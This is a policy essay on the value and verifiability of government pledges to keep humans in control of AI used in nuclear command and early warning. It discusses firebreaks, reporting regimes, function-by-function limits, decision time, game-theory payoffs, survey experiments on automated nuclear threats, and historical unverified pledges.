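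Firebreaks protect least against the danger that most worries critics of the pledges, which is that a president will believe the software's estimate and approve a launch. The barrier stops an electrical signal, but it would open as designed once the president approved. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "clearly insufficient", yet his barriers also depend on a human's decision. They mainly protect against a machine that launches by itself, which governments already say they reject. They would still be useful, because they would put that position into a form an inspector could examine.

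It is also hard to decide where a firebreak should go because, as Shanahan describes, many ordinary networks feed into nuclear command. Some satellites and radio links may carry both warning data and launch orders. A strict rule might keep AI out of the whole network, even the software that reroutes an order around jamming.

Commanders want nuclear weapons to work whenever the president orders a launch and never otherwise. They would also worry that a barrier meant to prevent other launches could fail and block one the president had ordered. Armed forces accepted that risk before, when they put electronic locks on warheads. They would probably accept it more readily for a simple switch than for a program that has to judge whether an action is "leading to" escalation.

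### Shared definitions and red lines

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contains an American set of proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese set by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson and Jiang both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals.

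Jiang proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. He also wants explicit red lines against AI ever deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

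The rules on cyberattacks cover interference with another country's warning systems, which the existing pledges do not. If a Chinese program malfunctioned and began disabling American warning computers, China would not have broken any promise about its own weapons, but an American president might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to begin.

These rules would be hard to check because the victim might detect an intrusion but be unable to tell whether a person had ordered it, the program had exceeded its instructions, or somebody else had hijacked it. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline for one government to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline is the part of the proposal closest to existing, because the two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

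A hotline helps only if somebody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" incident in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Even an explanation within minutes would be only a claim, although a government that had just been attacked by accident might badly want to believe it.

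The dialogue's work shows how hard it would be to agree on a shared definition. For Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the experts wrote two parallel lists, one American and one Chinese, and they were still adding terms in January 2026. Parallel lists help each side learn what the other means. But officials would find a single text harder still, because these scholars had no instructions to protect a negotiating position. "Meaningful human control" is also an awkward phrase to start with, because Russia rejects it and the Pentagon prefers "appropriate human judgment."

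Governments might do better to agree on specific cases than on a phrase. They could say whether an automatic launch rule counts as a human decision, or whether software may rate a warning without an officer's confirmation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends moving US–China discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could take up such questions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, another paper from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Xiao also favours starting with technical work, such as Sisson's proposed ranking of risks, alongside red lines that both countries recognise.

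The most serious problem with Sisson's rule is that it permits cyberattacks on nuclear command systems if a human starts them. Those attacks may be just as dangerous, and the rule could make them look acceptable. A complete ban would avoid this, but it might also forbid the spying that gives states some of their few clues about each other's software. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

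### Reports to an expert body

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts. The states would describe how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks, and the group could discuss further limits. In his September article, he adds that military officials should do the reporting and that independent audits should check whether they follow best practice. Resolution 80/23 asked only that states voluntarily inform relevant forums.

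Outsiders don't know what AI is doing in these systems, and governments could publish reports to inform them. A useful report would list the functions that use trained models, the steps that an officer must confirm, the number of false reports that officers caught, and anything that had changed since the last report. Governments are more likely to offer something vaguer, from which a rival would learn little, however long the report was. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for SIPRI, quotes the British defence ministry's answer to a parliamentary question about AI in nuclear command, which said only that the ministry was researching how to recognise and reduce the risks of AI "in sensitive applications".

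Even modest reports, though, would create a record that experts could compare over time and check against budgets and public testimony. For example, a standing group could have asked how the reworded American promise of May 2026 fit with US Strategic Command's statement that AI was now integral to its mission. A refusal to answer would also have been informative.

Kimball doesn't say who would carry out the audits. Auditors from the state's own government could get the necessary clearances, and the United States set a precedent with the fail-safe review of its nuclear forces that it began in 2022. Su and colleagues suggest that future reviews of this kind should cover technical failures of AI models. Foreign auditors would almost certainly not get access, so a rival would have to trust the government's own auditors instead of its military.

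Reports also involve the same trade-off between reassurance and secrecy as inspections do. This might be called a "transparency paradox", a phrase from the title of an article by José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender that Kimball cites. If a state disclosed that its warning software confused sunlit cloud with missile plumes, it would show that it was testing the software seriously, but it would also reveal how to fool the software. An accurate report could even cause alarm, because a government that admitted to letting software rate its warnings might convince its neighbours that it was likely to launch by mistake. A dishonest state could avoid both risks by writing a more comforting report.

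States could limit the damage from disclosure by reporting procedures instead of weaknesses. For example, they could report how many people must agree before a warning reaches the leader. This would give some indication of human control while revealing little about how to blind a sensor. But it would be weak evidence of effective control unless those people have separate sources of information.

Some states without nuclear weapons object to having any rules about how humans should decide on nuclear use, because they fear such rules would make that use seem legitimate. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini 2025), a policy brief republished by the European Leadership Network, reports that the United States dropped the human-control clause from its 2023 Political Declaration because of this fear. Saltini's confidential sources in the US government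 said that it wanted endorsements from countries in the Global South and from parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. An expert body could answer the concern as resolution 80/23 did, by stating that the rules apply only until nuclear weapons are eliminated, but the disagreement would probably come up at every meeting.

### Limits for each function

A single rule for all AI in nuclear command would treat software that schedules bomber maintenance like software that reports incoming missiles. Saltini would set limits according to three things:

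- the model's own properties, such as how reliable, transparent and secure it is;
- the job it does, either inside the nuclear command system or next to it;
- the amount of human control and redundancy around it.

An opaque image-recognition model would be very risky in early warning if nobody checked its results. The same kind of model might help if engineers had largely dealt with its errors and security flaws and it ran alongside another system. Saltini sees a use for hallucinations in war games, where they could present officers with situations nobody had planned for.

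Her guiding principle is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. This is stricter than the limit of 1 in 10 million that she and Pan proposed. Taken literally, the principle might rule out AI in early warning altogether, because no safeguard is perfect.

An earlier SIPRI paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), suggests a two-tier approach. All nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle of human control over nuclear decisions. They would then tell one another which nuclear-related systems worry them most, and agree on technical red lines for AI in particular command or delivery systems. The later SIPRI report adds that national regulators could borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on the providers of riskier systems.

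Neither SIPRI nor Saltini has published a full list of limits, but one might look like this:

| Function | Possible limit on AI | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicles that choose their own targets | No nuclear weapons on board | Whether a vehicle carries a warhead, if inspectors have access |
| Sending launch orders | No AI that can create or authorise an order | Circuits at the sites inspected |
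| Rating missile warnings | AI only alongside an independent system, with an officer confirming each rating | Sealed records of past alerts |
| Drafting strike options | Planners approve the list and see what the software left out | Almost nothing |
| Maintenance and training | None | No check needed |

Such a list would largely resolve the ambiguity of the word "critical" in the 2022 joint paper, because a government could no longer automate the rating of warnings and then say it had never considered that step critical.

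The proposal in the first row is the most promising for an early agreement. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, partly because they think no state yet operates one. They add that the ban might have to cover every vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise relabel a nuclear system as conventional. Russia's Poseidon, reportedly a nuclear-armed torpedo that steers itself, would be the obvious point of dispute. Negotiators would also have to explain why the ban didn't cover ordinary ballistic missiles, which fly themselves once launched. A person has already chosen the missile's target, but a radiation detector can't show that. A ban on putting nuclear warheads on any uncrewed vehicle except a missile would be cruder but much easier to inspect.

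The same report considers rules for behaviour as well as equipment. It cites the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which set rules for how the two countries' armed forces should act when they met. Similar rules might reduce the danger from AI used to find missile submarines, which the pledges do not cover. The report cites Australian, British and American tests of AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Other navies can sometimes see where ships and underwater drones go, but not what a computer does with the recordings afterwards. A checkable rule would therefore have to restrict where ships and drones may operate.

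The 2025 SIPRI paper on governance offers little hope of proof for the middle rows of the table. Su and colleagues call the access needed for verification in nuclear systems "practically impossible", even between cooperating states. They recommend starting with allies, who could develop common methods for testing military AI and later exchange the results of simulated attacks on their models. That might spread good practice, but Washington, Beijing and Moscow worry about the command systems of their rivals, not their allies.

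Saltini raises the most damaging objection to her own approach. AI can affect a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system, for example when an error from an ordinary intelligence platform reaches the president. A list of limits that leaves out such platforms would miss a large part of the problem, but one that includes them would cover much of the armed forces, and few governments would sign it. The nuclear powers would also need to update the list regularly as the technology changed, through talks they have barely begun.

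### More time to decide

Giving leaders more time to decide requires no inspection of software. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The simplest change would be to remove launch under attack from war plans, so that a country would retaliate only after warheads had landed. A stronger step would be to make a quick launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles.

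Britain, France and the United States have already accepted the general aim. As Su and colleagues point out, the three countries' 2022 working paper on human control also promised procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. This promise has attracted far less attention than the commitment to human control, although effective control requires time. American practice may be moving the other way, since US Strategic Command plans to use AI to speed up decision-making. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes both that plan and Shanahan's judgment that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

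A change of posture would affect the last row of the event tree above, which better software cannot improve. If a leader has to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions, a hallucinated attack will nearly always be exposed within about half an hour, because no warheads arrive. Suppose this cut the chance that a false report leads to a launch from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The total would fall to 1 in 10 million, which is Saltini and Pan's limit, with the same unreliable software. The numbers are still invented, but waiting would reduce the risk whatever the software's error rate.

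A promise to wait before launching is as hard to check as any other declaratory policy. During the Cold War, the official American doctrine was to absorb an attack first, but the military did not build its system around that doctrine. Physical changes, such as removing warheads from missiles, are easier to check. Inspectors could confirm that a missile had no warheads in the same way that they counted warheads under New START, and putting warheads back on a large force would take long enough for satellites to notice. These checks would not work for submarines at sea, but submarines also have the least need to fire quickly.

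The traditional objection is that a country that waits may lose its silo-based missiles. This loss would be serious but not decisive for the United States or Russia, which could still retaliate with submarines at sea, but it could be decisive for a state with few submarines or none. Separated warheads also create a danger because in a crisis each side might rush to put them back before the other did, which could look like preparation for an attack.

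AI makes these worries harder to overcome. Su and colleagues warn that a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may adopt launch on warning to preserve it.

A state that waits also has to decide who would order retaliation if its leader died in the first strike. It could give its officers that authority in advance, leave written instructions for its submarine captains, as British prime ministers do, or build something like Perimeter. A government that replaced launch under attack with an automatic system would have more time to decide but less human control, so a posture agreement would need to rule out that substitution explicitly.

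Kimball's sole-purpose declaration wouldn't by itself give leaders more time to decide, because a state that kept nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack could still launch on a false warning of one. The declaration would matter more in a conventional war that was going badly, when a leader might have days to consider using nuclear weapons first and AI might have shaped everything he knew about the fighting. It would commit him not to use them first, but a rival could not check beforehand that he would comply.

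## What an unverified pledge is still worth

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons can still have value even though a rival can check very little of what they promise. Governments keep many promises that nobody checks, sometimes because they never wanted to break them and sometimes because breaking them would harm their interests even without inspectors.

Critics say the pledges are trivial, since no leader wanted to hand the launch decision to a machine. They also say the pledges do harm by reassuring people about a launch by machine while AI spreads through early warning and planning. Both complaints can be right only if the public feared a machine launch that leaders had never planned, since a promise that everybody knows to be empty can't reassure anybody.

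### Whether anyone wanted to hand over the decision

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on nuclear use. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is limited evidence, since a military would be unlikely to advertise for a secret launch system. India seems equally uninterested. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two researchers at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, reports little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, given the priority it places on political control.

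The two former officials in the ChinaTalk interview largely concede the point for the United States. Pranay Vaddi says the government could have fed a war plan into a computer and let it run: "We could have done that a while ago, really, without AI." It didn't, because it regards nuclear use as a political decision that a president must make. Chris McGuire says removing the human would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, since the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders and trusts its crews to obey a launch order. Their concession carries some weight because both men worked on these commitments and might be expected to talk up their importance.

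But McGuire doesn't think the same is true everywhere. He says Russia's leaders have less confidence in their chain of command, and that an automated system "might actually be preferable" for them. Two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in a 2019 article quoted in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) that the United States might also need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", because they feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. No government has adopted their proposal, but it shows that serious people can want what the pledges forbid.

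The pledges also have no expiry date, while the complaint is about today's leaders. A government can give up an option most easily when nobody wants it, and a president in 2040 who does want it would first have to reverse a stated policy, which is a small but real obstacle.

The pledge is trivial only if read narrowly. The 2022 formula about "informing" decisions covers work that armed forces want to give to AI. A promise to keep humans in control of that work would constrain them, which may be why so few governments have made it.

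### False reassurance

Saltini and Pan make the second complaint, that rules such as "human in the loop" create a "false sense of security" because a state can follow them and still run a high risk of accidental launch.

A question about what AI is doing in nuclear command can get an answer that covers only who decides to use the weapons. Vaddi recounts an example, though not to make this point. During the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, a spokesperson said the department still required a human in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons and wasn't considering a change. That fully addresses concerns about who makes the decision, but not concerns about warning software.

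Saltini and Pan offer no evidence that the pledges have given anyone a false sense of security. Specialists seem, if anything, more worried than before. AI Frontiers complains that researchers and funders are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons, and notes that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited AI in nuclear decision-making when it moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been. Legislators and voters who hear only the slogan are more likely to be misled, but without a pledge the software would be the same and they would have one less official statement to question.

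### What officials can do with a sentence

Defenders say the pledges rule out a real option, give officials and legislators a standard to cite, guide what the armed forces buy, and give diplomats something to define. The Soviet proposal for automatic retaliation and the American one of 2019 are enough to show that the option is real.

The second has some support from Congress. About two years after human control appeared in the 2022 posture review, Congress wrote a version into law. Vaddi says legislators also told the department to make sure that AI didn't bring new risks to its strategic forces. An official who objects to a design can now cite a statute, not just a private opinion. Congress might have legislated without the posture review, but it was working with an idea the executive had already accepted.

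A pledge's effect on procurement is harder to judge. A programme office could reject a launch system that had no human step, and contractors who know this probably wouldn't offer one, but no public case shows a pledge changing what the Pentagon bought. Vaddi says the same legislation promoted machine learning for the upstream work of combining sensor data and intelligence. A pledge can steer engineers away from automating the launch but give them almost no guidance on how to build the warning display.

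A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use might lead to further commitments. McGuire would probably accept a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, at least for the foreseeable future. He reasons that such a system would add so little once nuclear weapons are in use that a norm against it might be worth more. The United States has already complained about the risk of accidents with Russia's Poseidon torpedo, and its complaints would be more convincing if it renounced similar weapons itself.

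McGuire says that he and his colleagues intended the American commitment to prompt a similar one from China, which rarely says anything about nuclear policy. This led to the Biden–Xi sentence. Vaddi says that most of the discussion he sees outside government is now about how to turn that sentence into "something real". He acknowledges that this is difficult because it requires knowing how each military is adopting AI, which he calls "a well-kept secret".

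So far the pledges have led to little further progress. Resolution 80/23 tried to build on them, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it, not even those that had made the pledges.

### When a promise needs no checking

A state will keep a promise without inspectors if it would have done the same thing anyway. Simple game theory shows when that holds. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

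Two states, A and B, each choose between keeping human control and automating launch. If both keep human control, each scores 0. Each automated system lowers both states' scores by 4 points, whoever owns it, because it adds a risk of accidental nuclear war. It also benefits its owner by making retaliation more certain if a first strike kills the leadership.

In the first table, that benefit is worth only 1 point, because each state already trusts its surviving officers and submarines to retaliate. A's score comes first in each cell.

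| Automation is worth 1 point | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 0, 0 | −4, −3 |
| A automates | −3, −4 | −7, −7 |

If B keeps human control, A scores 0 by doing the same and −3 by automating. If B automates, A scores −4 with human control and −7 without it. A is better off with human control either way, and so is B. Neither needs to check the other's choice before making its own, though each would still like to know whether it is exposed to the other's accident risk.

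In the second table, both leaders fear that a first strike would kill them and leave nobody to retaliate. The benefit of automation rises to 6 points, and the accident risk stays the same.

| Automation is worth 6 points | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A automates | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Now A gains 2 points by automating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and end up at −2, although both would prefer 0. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each state does better by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own.

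On McGuire's account, the United States belongs in the first table, but Russia may belong in the second. If so, Russia would automate and score 2, while the United States would keep human control and score −4. The American pledge would be sincere and need no inspectors, but it wouldn't remove the danger from Russia.

With these numbers, a state automates when it gains more than the 4 points it loses through its own accident risk. That decision depends on what its leaders believe. A leader who thinks his engineers have built a system that can't fail puts the accident loss near zero, and might automate even for the 1-point benefit in the first table.

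A promise to keep humans in control could hold if leaders have other ways to make retaliation certain. A leader can authorize generals in advance to launch, which secures much of the benefit of automation while leaving the decision to humans, but he has to trust the generals. Forces that would survive a first strike also reduce the benefit of automating. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call strengthening those forces the surest protection for nuclear-armed states and add that it could weaken the temptation to automate.

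A penalty could also deter a state from breaking its promise. In the second table, breaking the promise gains 2 points, so a penalty of more than 2 would be enough if it were certain to follow. If the chance of detection were only one in five, the penalty would have to exceed 10. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments announce in advance that they will impose penalties, such as sanctions, on any state that their intelligence services catch building an automatic launch system. They also want a binding agreement that each member writes into its own law. They accept that compliance would be extremely hard, "if not impossible", to verify, but argue that a formal commitment would still make the consequences of breaking it more serious.

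### Threatening with a machine

A state might also automate nuclear launch decisions to frighten its rivals. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe because carrying them out would probably bring a nuclear attack in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A computer programmed to launch might have the same effect, since the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop it.

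Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Putin kept control of the decision in one version, while in the other AI would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support Britain joining the attack.

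In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two threats. Those who read the automated one put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also more opposed to crossing Putin's line; 20% were "strongly opposed", versus 10.9% of the other group.

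The first experiment's wording may have contributed to its result, because participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out that wording. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament. There were too few of them to divide into groups, so every MP read both threats in random order, after a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear use. The preprint gives their average answers:

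| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to attacking (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people in a sample of this size. So some were readier to back down, even though MPs overall didn't find the automated threat significantly more believable or see a significantly greater risk of accidents.

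Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, and so more cautious, when they couldn't reason with the machine that would decide. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Because each MP saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing and felt they ought to give different answers, but Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this problem in such designs.

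The results suggest a modest advantage for automation. Among MPs, a state gained more by making an explicit nuclear threat (0.39 points on the scale) than by then automating that threat (a further 0.18). In the first experiment, 42–47% of the public still supported crossing Putin's line. The experiments also removed what would be the hardest part in practice, a government's uncertainty about whether the automated system was switched on. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that it was on.

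That uncertainty makes bluffing attractive, because a state that falsely claims to have an automatic system might get some of the advantage without the risk of accidents. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that rivals couldn't easily expose the lie, since no state would share the program's source code. They add that others would be less likely to believe later claims from a state caught bluffing. In the first payoff table, a state with no fear of losing its leaders would be tempted by a real system if the system's power to frighten were worth more than 3 points.

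An unverified pledge still has some value when a state automates nuclear weapons use to frighten others. Automation can frighten people only if they know about it, so the state has to announce it and contradict its own pledge in public, which anyone can see without an inspector. A bluff would contradict the pledge just as openly. When the experiments came out in January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz could write that Russia had made no such commitment. Russia has since told other governments that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs, and a threat like the one in the survey would contradict that statement.

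It is doubtful how much this would restrain a leader in a war. A leader who wanted to look reckless might even welcome the shock of breaking a promise. The argument also doesn't apply to a system meant only to guarantee retaliation, which a state may prefer to keep secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

### Three promises that nobody could check

Governments have made unverified promises about terrible weapons before, with very different results.

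The closest parallel is Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin's January 1994 agreement to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. The text in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994) says that by 30 May the missiles "will not be targeted", and that the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces day to day as if they were enemies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types then carried no targeting information, and the older Minuteman III, which had to have a target setting, was aimed at the open ocean.

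Detargeting was easy to reverse. The Federation says a missile can be retargeted in "seconds to minutes", and Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, calls the pact "symbolic only" because the wartime targets stayed in the missiles' computer memory. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports the defenders' reply that a missile launched by accident would at least not reach a strategic target. Bruce Blair disputed even that, saying that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically switch back to their old targets.

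Detargeting is also the best evidence for the complaint that pledges give false reassurance. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, Waller (1997) told a House subcommittee that Clinton and his senior officials had claimed at least 147 times in under three years that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. On 24 January 1995, Clinton told Congress that "not a single Russian missile is pointed at the children of America". Two days earlier, the commander of Russia's missile forces had said on American television that he could retarget and launch most of his weapons within minutes. The day after the speech, the Russian military mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American attack.

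Clinton's statement may well have been true on the night he made it. It misled people because it described where the missiles were pointing but not how quickly that could change. "A human is in the loop" could mislead in the same way, by describing who gives the order but not who or what informed that person. Waller was a hostile source who wanted missile defences and blamed detargeting for the lack of them. He shows that officials oversold the agreement, but not that Congress or the public relaxed because of it.

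The agreement had some value as a sign of better relations, but that value faded as relations worsened. By August 2023, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry press release (2023), people in Russia were calling for the country to end the arrangements and aim its missiles at the United States and Britain again.

China's no-first-use policy has lasted much longer. On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. No one can inspect that intention, but for decades China kept a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads away from their missiles, an arrangement poorly suited to a surprise attack. This made the promise believable to many analysts, though not to the Pentagon. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982 but persuaded far fewer people, because its forces in Europe looked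 ready for early nuclear use. Russia dropped the policy in 1993.

China's evidence is getting weaker. Its arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, by Schwartz and Horowitz's figures, and the Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch on warning. China could say that launching on warning is consistent with no first use, since it would fire only after an enemy had. But if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first without intending to. Software that assessed the warning could therefore cause China to break its no-first-use pledge while keeping its pledge of human control, because a human would still have given the order.

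The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a warning about relying on unverified pledges. The Soviet Union secretly violated it even though it was a binding treaty, which no human-control pledge is. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 after deciding that it didn't need them alongside its nuclear arsenal, so it gave up little by signing, as in the first payoff table. Soviet leaders saw real military value in biological weapons, and defectors later said that many people in the Soviet programme assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. When anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

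The treaty failed to stop the programme, but it had some use once the truth came out. When Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, he had to present the programme as something to end, because his country had signed a clear ban. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, although the visits stopped within a few years. A human-control pledge would give a future Russian or American leader much less to admit to. The Soviet Union had promised not to make a particular kind of weapon, but a government that had let software write its warnings and rank its options could accurately say it had never promised not to do so.
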